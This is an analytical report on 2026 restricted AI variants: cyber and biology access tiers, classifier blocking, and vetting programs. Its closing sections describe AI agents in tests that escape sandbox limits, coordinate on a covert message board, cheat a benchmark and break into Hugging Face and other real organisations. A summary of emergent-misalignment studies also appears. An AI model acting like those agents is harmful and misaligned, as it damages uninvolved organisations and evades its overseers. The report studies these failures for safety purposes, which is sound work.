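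The blogger thezvi defended the trade-off in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that the public was never going to get unrestricted Mythos, so the realistic alternative to being sent back to Opus 5% of the time was using Opus all the time. This is a good defense of releasing Fable when Anthropic did, but it is less helpful to the engineer, who gets little from Fable on the work where she needs a stronger model.

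Anthropic has since reduced the number of interruptions twice. With version 5.1, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users had wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. Version 5.2 then cut cybersecurity blocks by about another 60% in early testing, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

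If both reductions applied fully to the same user, about a sixth of the original blocks would remain. This estimate is rough because the first figure covers interventions per session for some users, and the second covers blocks in three of Anthropic's own products.

Fewer blocks may also reflect a change in what Anthropic allows, rather than a more accurate classifier. Since version 5.1, anyone can use Fable to look for flaws in source code, but not in compiled programs. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often don't. The change helps the engineer if she can read the source code of the software on her server, but it doesn't help someone analyzing malware, who usually has only the compiled program.

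A better measure is how often Fable blocks clearly defensive work. Anthropic sampled real security-related sessions from older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but still more than Claude Opus 5, a less capable model with a smaller safety margin. Anthropic says the safeguards in version 5.2 are as robust as before despite the fall in blocks.

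### Mythos inside other products

Anthropic also lets people benefit from Mythos without prompting it directly. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and suggests fixes, could now run on Mythos. Any customer with an enterprise plan can use it. Anthropic was also working with security companies to build Mythos into their products.

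A user of such a product receives a result, such as a security alert or a suggested patch, and cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic considers this much safer than direct access because a malicious user cannot steer the model. This should be safer, and it also spares a small hospital the work of vetting and training. The results can still be dual-use, because a report of an unfixed flaw is useful to an attacker if other organizations run the same code. It therefore matters whether customers scan only code they own, as Anthropic intends.

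### The Cyber Verification Program

Defenders who need to direct the model themselves can apply to the Cyber Verification Program. Until October, it offered a single level of access to Anthropic's less capable Opus and Sonnet models, while Mythos was mainly for Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers, which all include Mythos but differ in which safeguards Anthropic relaxes.

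Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the support page for applicants, sets out the rules:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Authorized penetration testing, simulated attacks, exploit development | Authorized testing of critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques |
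| Applicants | Organizations and individuals | Organizations only | Organizations only |
| Users | No default limit for organizations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Penetration testing means trying to break into a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. A red team does this or simulates a whole attack. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfer systems. Anthropic is moving existing Glasswing members into this tier. Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and the mass destruction of data.

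Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher tiers. For Defense Access, individuals show a government ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organizations provide their registration details. All applicants describe their security work. Penetration testing firms that want Red Team Access need one recognized credential, such as a testing accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. Smaller firms without one need a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, two certified testers and recent proof of work for a client. Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they have permission to test critical systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access.

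Security requirements also rise with the level of access. Defense Access customers must use multi-factor authentication, in which a password alone is not enough to log in. They must also replace, at least every seven days, the keys that let software use the model. From December 15, Anthropic will also require a login method that resists phishing and will stop accepting long-lived keys. Red Team customers need company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks. Specialized customers also need single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection. As in OpenAI's program, organizations attest to these controls themselves.

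#### How a hospital group would apply

A hospital group might have a security team of 60 and a penetration-testing unit of eight, all using one Claude Enterprise account. An account owner would submit a single application for Red Team Access. To show that the group has a security program, the owner could upload a current certificate for a recognized security standard. The application would also name the testing unit and its lead, and include either a certification its members hold or a redacted test report. Because the hospitals are critical infrastructure, the owner would add their listing in the sector's registry.

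The owner also has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This partly addresses OpenAI's problem of knowing whether a customer has permission to attack a particular server. But the owner confirms this only in general terms, at the time of application. Anthropic's list of evidence does not include the systems the unit may test, so the company may have little way to check whether the permission covers a particular request.

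Anthropic can grant the group Defense Access while it finishes the longer Red Team review. Once Anthropic has granted both, an administrator gives Red Team Access to the eight testers and Defense Access to the security team. Everyone else in the group keeps the ordinary safeguards. Only people in the unit named in the application can join the Red Team tier later. On a cheaper Team plan, the group could get only Defense Access and would have to give it to every user on the account.

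The engineer with the vulnerable server now has a better chance of getting help. Defense Access covers checking whether a flaw is real, but exploit development belongs to the Red Team tier. If Mythos still blocks her request, she can take it to the testing unit. This takes some time, but it leaves exploit writing to people whose tests need approval in advance.

If the group hires an outside company for its tests, that company must submit its own application and get separate approval to serve clients. The group probably couldn't get Specialized Access for ordinary hospital systems, because running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organization.

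#### Monitoring and withdrawal

Members generally have to let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse. For Mythos, the standard retention period is 30 days, and Anthropic promises to log any human access to the data and not to train new models on it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a planned alternative in which prompts and answers stay in the customer's own systems and Anthropic's automated monitoring checks them there. Until that is available, eligible customers already exempt from data retention can remain exempt. These exemptions, like OpenAI's zero data retention, make past misuse harder to investigate.

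Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access. It decides on applications for the other tiers itself, and says it may narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. In an earlier version of the program's rules, Anthropic said it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake.

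Vetting is especially important because the model cannot reliably check what users tell it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than the older Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization it could not verify. When Mythos 5.1's classifiers are relaxed, a customer who lies about having permission may therefore get more help from it than from Opus 5.

### What Mythos adds

Outside tests support Anthropic's view that Mythos Preview was a substantial advance, at least at attacking systems. Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), cites AISI's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulations of multi-step attacks. XBOW, a security company, found it well ahead of existing models in a test of web exploits. It also performed best on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, though Anthropic had supported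 the development of both tests.

In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.1 had a clearer lead over Opus 5 in exploiting software flaws than in finding them. In one test on open-source software, Mythos found flaws in 78.7% of trials and Opus in 79.4%, but Mythos reached the highest level of exploitation on 17 targets and Opus on four. In another test, which started from known crashes in the Firefox browser, Mythos built a working exploit in 98.0% of trials and Opus in 52.4%. That test left out some of the browser's usual defenses.

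This supports restricting Mythos, since its clearest advantage was in the skill that attackers need most. It also suggests that defenders who mainly wanted to find flaws lost less from the restriction than the publicity around Mythos implied. The gap in finding flaws may have grown since then. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards.

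Despite these results, Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two risk tiers for cybersecurity. The higher tier is for models that can carry out whole operations without human help and develop new kinds of attack. Anthropic added stronger safeguards anyway because it thought the model was approaching the higher tier.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Project Glasswing found far more flaws than developers could quickly repair. In its May report, Anthropic said that it and its partners had found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Comparing these counts doesn't show how much of the increase came from the better model and how much from a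 more thorough search.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these serious flaws and confirmed 90.6% as real, but agreed with the severity rating in only 62.4% of cases. Anthropic had told the projects' maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and the maintainers had fixed 75.

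Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of repairs. Many maintainers were still within the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before it becomes public, and some had probably made repairs without announcing them. Maintainers were also overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* notes that even a finished repair protects only those who install it.

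By October, the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). A month later, the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public record of its open-source work. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings, only 217 of them marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings to the record but only 15 fixes.

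VulnCheck also questioned the quality of the findings. The record marked 1,654 as duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. This is far worse than the 94.2% accuracy Anthropic claimed for its findings overall, though curl is only one project.

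VulnCheck's comparison of fixes with total findings is too harsh a measure of the whole project. Maintainers can't repair flaws they haven't heard about, and as of May Anthropic had told them about only 1,596 of its 23,019 candidate flaws. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, adds that outsiders can measure only the open-source work. When companies such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly repair their own software, those fixes do not appear in the record. The slow progress on open-source software is still a serious problem because so many other products depend on it.

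Companies that scan their own code seem to repair flaws faster than open-source projects do. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, customers used Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to repair over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic thinks they were faster mainly because they were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs often depend on volunteers. Giving more people a stronger model will not help much where too few people are available to check and install repairs.

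By October, Anthropic (2026) had acknowledged that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It announced more help for open-source projects and critical infrastructure operators, including engineers who would work on site. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* had warned that finding flaws faster could create systemic risk if repairs fail to keep pace. Attackers who find the same flaws need only one that remains open, so confirming many flaws gives defenders limited protection until they repair them.

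### Who counts as a defender

The program also gives Anthropic a great deal of power over security research. The anonymous commentator claudenews (2026) welcomed the three tiers in *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use* but objected that they let the company decide what counts as responsible research. The commentator also noted that surveillance is part of what members accept in exchange for access, and that much depends on how narrowly Anthropic uses it. A researcher whom Anthropic wrongly rejects could lose work to a competitor with a stronger model, even if both have the same skills and the same permission from their clients.

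Anthropic has acknowledged that it should not settle such questions alone. When it launched Project Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body with members from government and industry might eventually be best placed to do this work. After the June suspension, it called for regulation that applies equally to all leading developers, and for a "durable, transparent process" for government involvement in releases. It has also published the criteria for the Cyber Verification Program, so applicants can see what they need. The requirements were harder to see when Anthropic chose Glasswing partners itself.

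Published criteria make the decisions more predictable, but Anthropic still writes the criteria, applies them and judges any violations. The program's rules provide no appeal outside the company. The government's role in the top tier provides some check on Anthropic, but it does not help researchers who are denied access to the lower tiers.

The criteria also exclude some legitimate professionals. Individuals can get only Defense Access, and the route for smaller testing firms requires at least two certified testers. A self-employed penetration tester with years of experience but no accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw could not get Red Team Access, even with written permission from every client. OpenAI lets individuals apply for its equivalent tier. Anthropic's rule makes it harder for a lone attacker to pose as a professional, but it also shuts out genuine freelancers.

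## Biology models for vetted researchers

OpenAI offers its biology variant, GPT-Rosalind, only to organizations because it relies on them to supervise the people who use it. By contrast, a freelance penetration tester can apply for its security variant. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced the first version in April, for approved business customers in the US. An updated version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, followed in June with a system card.

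Anthropic has no separate biology variant. It uses classifiers to block professional biology research in Fable, and relaxes its safeguards for vetted scientists. Both companies worry that their strongest models could help someone make a biological weapon, but for now they block different amounts of ordinary biology.

### How GPT-Rosalind-5.5 differs from GPT-5.5

According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI made the model by training GPT-5.5 further on life-science data and teaching it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, and it keeps GPT-5.5's refusals in cybersecurity.

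OpenAI's biology model for vetted researchers refuses requests based on their apparent purpose instead of their subject. A request that mentions a weapon is easy to recognize, but a careful attacker would describe the same work as ordinary research, and a model trained to help with advanced research is unlikely to refuse it. OpenAI therefore calls trusted access the "primary safeguard" for this variant.

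OpenAI also chose not to use the automated monitors that block unsafe answers from its general models in real time. It still looks for misuse with classifiers, account data, information from customers and, in some cases, reviews by specialists. OpenAI can restrict or end a customer's access based on these checks, but by then the user may already have the answer. How much OpenAI can review also depends on how each customer has set up the model.

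Leaving out real-time blocking is easier to defend in biology than in cybersecurity. An attacker can run a finished exploit within minutes, while someone who wants to make a biological weapon still has a lot of laboratory work to do after getting an answer. That leaves more time to detect misuse and intervene. Blocking would also keep interrupting legitimate customers, whose work involves many of the topics it would have to flag. But the argument depends on how well the later checks work, and the system card has no figures on how often they detect misuse or how long they take.

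### The tests and the High rating

OpenAI tested GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on both useful research and abilities that could contribute to serious harm. On Labwork Bench, which tests whether a model can predict how changes to a laboratory procedure affect the result, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. The test uses private data, so neither model should have seen the answers in training. The improvement was smaller in medicinal chemistry, where OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* reports 27.5% for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and 25.1% for GPT-5.5.

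OpenAI also created a broader test that covers seven kinds of research task in seven fields. *LifeSciBench* ranks GPT-Rosalind first of five models on it. Joy Jiao of OpenAI told R&D World, a trade publication, that outside experts wrote the scoring rules and a separate group of experts checked them. However, the answers were graded by GPT-5.5, another OpenAI model, which could bias the comparison with other developers' models. OpenAI's plan to put parts of its tests on independent leaderboards is therefore useful.

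For the risk assessment, OpenAI used six tests:

- ProtocolQA Open-Ended
- TroubleshootingBench
- Biorisk knowledge
- Multi-select virology troubleshooting
- Hard-negative protein binding prediction
- DNA sequence design for transcription factor binding

ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench measure whether a model can find and correct mistakes in laboratory procedures. ProtocolQA has 108 questions based on published procedures. TroubleshootingBench has 156, based on procedures that scientists have used themselves and that are not available online. TroubleshootingBench is probably more informative about uplift, since its questions are harder to answer by searching the internet.

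OpenAI set a level of concern for some tests. For protein binding, it proposed 50% correct answers, because a biological project has many steps and a model that is unreliable at one can hold back the whole project. For DNA design, it chose an 80% win rate against a freely available program, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 fell well short of that.

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every test except virology troubleshooting. OpenAI rated it High but not Critical in biology and chemistry, the same as GPT-5.5. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then approved the plan for the model's safeguards.

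The system card also includes GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computing power to answer. It did better than GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on the tests of virology and of creating biological threats. OpenAI had expected this because it had not trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 specifically in either area. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 was therefore not OpenAI's most capable model in the areas of greatest concern, and the main reason to restrict it, as with GPT-5.6-Cyber, is that it refuses less.

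### Results carried over from GPT-5.5

OpenAI did not repeat the whole assessment for the new variant. It considered the model's abilities outside biology comparable to GPT-5.5's and published no new results for them. It reported that cybersecurity skills were no better than GPT-5.5's, without giving scores. For the ability to speed up AI research, it relied on its earlier finding that GPT-5.5 was below High, because the added biology data was unrelated to that work.

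The earlier assessment was fairly broad. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published six weeks before, describes a full set of safety tests, testers' attempts to misuse the model in cybersecurity and biology, and feedback from nearly 200 early users.

Carrying over capability results seems reasonable here. Training aimed at biology raised the Labwork Bench score by about seven percentage points, so it is unlikely to have produced a large jump in an unrelated field. Carrying over the results would be harder to defend if GPT-5.5 had been just below a threshold, since even a small improvement could change the rating.

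It is risky to assume that a model's behavior stays the same after specialized training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious answers on subjects unrelated to code, such as arguing that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model gave none.

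The same researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code, but in examples where users had requested it for a security class. This model did not show the broader change, so the effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions, not just on whether the material is dangerous. That is somewhat reassuring about GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which OpenAI trained on material meant to support beneficial research.

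In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found similar effects after training models on incorrect advice in fields such as health. Further training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behavior. Developers can therefore often repair this kind of damage with little extra training, but they have to test for it first.

A more likely problem for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is that it refuses too few requests outside biology. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) showed that further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless. OpenAI deliberately trained its model to refuse fewer biology questions, which could also make it refuse fewer questions about chemistry or cybersecurity.

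OpenAI says GPT-Rosalind-5.5 received the same safety training as GPT-5.5, which should reduce this risk. But the system card does not report how often the new model refuses requests for help with biological weapons. OpenAI already had refusal tests for GPT-5.5 and could have published results from running them on this model. This omission is more serious than the missing test of AI research ability, because those refusals are the main limit left in the model itself.

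### What organizations must show

OpenAI has several routes to its models for biology:

| Route | Open to | What they can use |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organizations | OpenAI's general models |
| GPT-Rosalind | Organizations doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit | The biology variant |
| Government pathway | Selected public bodies in the US and allied countries | The biology variant, for approved public health and biodefense work |
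| Rosalind Biodefense | Developers of defensive tools | The biology variant, with OpenAI sponsoring access |

To get access to GPT-Rosalind, an organization must have a legitimate life-science mission and a credible use for the model. It must also show that it oversees its research properly and can control who uses the model. OpenAI runs business verification and compliance checks on applicants outside government. Approved organizations must limit access to people who need it, train them, guard against misuse by insiders, and remove users who no longer need the model.

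For the general-model tier, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks customers to confirm that staff can report misconduct and that a named person is responsible for detecting insider threats. Customers must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse or unauthorized access. A false statement on the application is a breach of contract, and most customers must cover OpenAI's costs if their violation of the terms leads to a third-party claim.

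These conditions give an organization good reasons to supervise its staff. They also suit biology, where much advanced work already takes place in institutions with shared laboratories and safety rules. But an honest organization can still employ a dishonest person, and OpenAI mostly leaves the choice of individual users to the customer. The US government, by contrast, clears each individual who handles a select agent, a pathogen or toxin on its restricted list. A qualified biologist without an institution cannot apply to OpenAI.

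OpenAI introduced the government pathway and the biodefense program together, shortly before it released GPT-Rosalind-5.5. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI invites teams to work on tasks such as detecting outbreaks early, modeling epidemics and screening DNA orders. It sponsors their use of the model and helps them launch their tools. One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, is testing whether GPT-Rosalind can help identify dangerous orders sent to DNA manufacturers.

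The government pathway is for agencies and research institutions that work on public health or biodefense. OpenAI also named Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine organization, as partners. An official mission makes an applicant easier to verify, but the dual-use problem remains because government scientists who assess biological threats may need to ask about the same capabilities that OpenAI wants to keep from attackers.

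In September, OpenAI ended the research preview and opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organizations worldwide. Approved organizations will also get new Rosalind models as they come out, so an approval can outlast the model a customer applied for, as with Daybreak Red.

### Anthropic's biology classifiers

Anthropic took a more restrictive approach with Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with a classifier that redirected almost all biology questions to a less capable Opus model. Anthropic knew this would affect many harmless requests, but it expected a more precise classifier to delay the release by weeks or months.

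Some AI researchers reacted angrily at the launch, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Anthropic had promoted Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery and scientific research, but people who asked about biology or chemistry found that an older model was answering them.

Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the set of rules that defines which biology content to block. The company described harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. On August 7, it reported that the update had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Fable could now help users understand symptoms, interpret test results and learn about biology, and doctors could use it for more of their clinical work.

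The reduction is large partly because the original classifier was so broad, and the reduction does not measure how many dangerous requests the new one misses. Anthropic checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement did not include a miss rate.

The update did little for professional biologists. Fable still handed over questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. In late August, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted Claude subscriptions to scientists around the world, but those in biology and chemistry could still use only Opus models for their research.

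### The Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic had planned from the start to make exceptions for some scientists. In June, The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that selected researchers would get Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity safeguards still on. By late August, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in an access program it was developing with the US government.

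Anthropic now calls its route for these users the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are more permissive for biology. Anthropic describes these as a "refined set of safeguards", which suggests that some biology requests remain blocked even for vetted users. If so, the program is more cautious than both the plan The Decoder described and OpenAI's decision not to use real-time blocking for GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

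By November, vetted organizations in the program could use Mythos 5.2. Including the Opus and Sonnet models is also useful because they have their own biology safeguards, and a scientist who does not need the strongest model may want to use a cheaper one with fewer interruptions.

The 30-day data retention for Mythos may be a problem for a drug company whose questions reveal compounds it has not yet patented. The exemptions Anthropic describes for Mythos 5.2 cover only cybersecurity customers, so drug companies may have to wait for the planned system that keeps data on the customer's side.

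### The cost of broad blocking

How much biologists lose by not having the restricted model depends on how much better it is than the one they can use. In Anthropic's protein design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, only slightly more than the 82.6% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. Opus 5.5 also beat the earlier Mythos 5.1, which scored 79.1%. For this kind of work, relaxing the safeguards on Opus might help researchers more than giving them Mythos.

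However, one test cannot represent all of biology, and Anthropic's own researchers have found Mythos useful. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes results the company obtained with a combination of Mythos and Opus models while its most capable model blocked life-science research for customers. The difference in access was defensible because Anthropic could supervise its own staff closely. But it also gave the company a head start over outside scientists in the same field, which is a good reason for Anthropic to vet them promptly.

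Blocking has less effect on scientists in other fields. On a general test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The difference came from tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. The effect is much larger than this average difference for the minority of users whose daily work falls within the blocked area.

OpenAI's general models cause similar problems, though the company has not blocked biology as broadly. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, a help page about access for selected institutions, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

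Life.ru's *Anthropic закрыла учёным доступ к Claude из-за риска создания биооружия* (2026), a Russian news report citing The New York Times, says that Anthropic blocked the accounts of several scientists whose research could have helped someone make biological weapons, though the company could not establish whether they intended any harm. If the report is accurate, it shows why vetting before access is useful. A reviewer who knows a scientist's employer and project is more likely to tell suspicious work from ordinary research than one who sees only the conversations.

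### The case for caution

Anthropic mainly argues that a mistake in biology could be catastrophic. It concluded from its tests that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help, including some they could not find elsewhere. It also pointed out that legitimate work on vaccines and medicines can involve the same dangerous materials as weapons work, so an attacker can disguise their work as a plausible project. As evidence that the threat is real, it cited a US intelligence assessment that several countries probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs.

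Anthropic also has commercial reasons to serve biologists. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how Benchling, a laboratory software company, was already using Claude to help researchers organize data and ask better questions. Blocking such customers from the strongest model costs Anthropic money, so its concern about biorisk is probably sincere, though its estimate of the risk could still be wrong.

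Outsiders have little evidence for checking the estimate. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique of Anthropic's chemical and biological risk assessment, objects that the company relied largely on subjective evidence. Anthropic had given outside reviewers a nearly final version of the model to assess other risks, such as the model acting on its own, but disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risks. The critique also says the company should test the model with more computing power or explain why the amount it used was enough, because too little could make the model look less dangerous than it is.

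The intelligence assessment only partly supports blocking the public. A state weapons program already has trained scientists and laboratories, and it may be able to place someone inside an approved organization. It can also use open biological models such as Evo 2, which anyone can download. Broad blocking is probably more useful against individuals and small groups, who have fewer alternatives and would find it harder to pass an organization's vetting.

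On balance, Anthropic's initial caution was reasonable as a temporary measure. Biologists could still use an Opus model, and users in other fields got Fable earlier. But the argument for blocking a virology question does not apply to a patient's question about a blood test, and it weakened for professional research once Anthropic had a way to vet scientists. The remaining burden now depends largely on how quickly the company reviews applications and how many legitimate researchers it turns away.

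## Accidents during testing with reduced safeguards

A model variant can cause harm before any customer has access to it, and vetting customers cannot prevent that harm. Developers measure dangerous abilities by testing models with some safeguards off, so during these tests they are running a permissive variant themselves. In 2026, several models being tested this way broke into the systems of organizations that had no part in the tests.

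### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, the test of exploit writing, broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never intended to release. The model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Sol also took part, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts Sol's share of the activity at roughly 5%, based on a review by METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk.

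According to OpenAI (2026), the models were set to refuse less often in cybersecurity and ran without the classifiers that protect the public versions. The test also lacked the automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI recommends to customers. The company already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but did not run them on this test.

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. The agents got around both limits and used an internal software service as a message board. Greenblatt reports that about 1,200 of them used the board between July 7 and 13, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

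Very hard tasks seem to have contributed. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most agents had already found their answers by cheating, but many kept going because they expected the scoring program to reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the program did not check for this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

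Some agents declined to take part and called the activity unethical in their reasoning. Another stopped to consider whether it had permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after a second agent posted "GO". The models' training evidently gave them some restraint, but other agents could persuade them to abandon it.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of at least one. OpenAI's technical report adds that they took login credentials, obtained some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. Tampering could have spread the damage to the many people who download those files. The agents also got into four accounts on other online services, using login details already exposed on the internet.

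The agents also targeted OpenAI's own systems, and by July 19 they had administrator control of one of its research clusters, though the company found no effect on customer data or products. OpenAI has stressed that Astra, the model it later rated Critical, was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. But according to the technical report, a different internal model from Astra's family took part in the July 19 activity inside OpenAI.

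### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had seen parts of the problem weeks earlier:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security alert leads responders to the test, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that someone has taken over the internal service, and take it offline |
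| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an AI agent system |
| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the test |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face and informs the company |
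| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

The June alert is the most troubling entry because the test continued even after the monitoring tool detected the activity and responders traced it to agents using the message board. The leaders who handled the July 5 outage never learned why the board mattered. Better detection would not have been enough without a clear rule about when to stop the test.

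Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before it knew whose model was responsible. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI publicly disclosed its own role within a day of learning of it. It didn't mention the warnings from May and June in that first account, but described them later.

Hugging Face investigated the attack with open-weight models, and OpenAI gave the company trusted access only afterwards. Willison considers the incident the strongest case yet that uneven access to models makes software harder to secure. The attacking models had reduced refusals, so a defender limited to the public versions would have been at a disadvantage.

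### Three intrusions in Anthropic's tests, then a fourth

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model broke into a real organization's systems. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. They ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring, but they had their normal safety training, which OpenAI's models did not.

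In each test, the model had to retrieve a piece of hidden information from a fictional target and was told it had no internet access. But the connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the test environments, had misunderstood each other. The models could therefore reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment.

Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. The research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

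Anthropic began its review on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and found the three incidents the next day. It notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organizations on July 27, then published its account on July 30. The earliest intrusions dated from April, and the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed them.

In August, while collecting records for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found a fourth intrusion that the search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried it out in January, during another set of runs with internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The intrusion had gone unnoticed for about seven months until Anthropic prepared for METR's review, which is a good argument for outside review.

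Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It later conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had also cited the research model's decision to stop as grounds for optimism, but that decision may have been luck, since the model continued the attack in most reruns.

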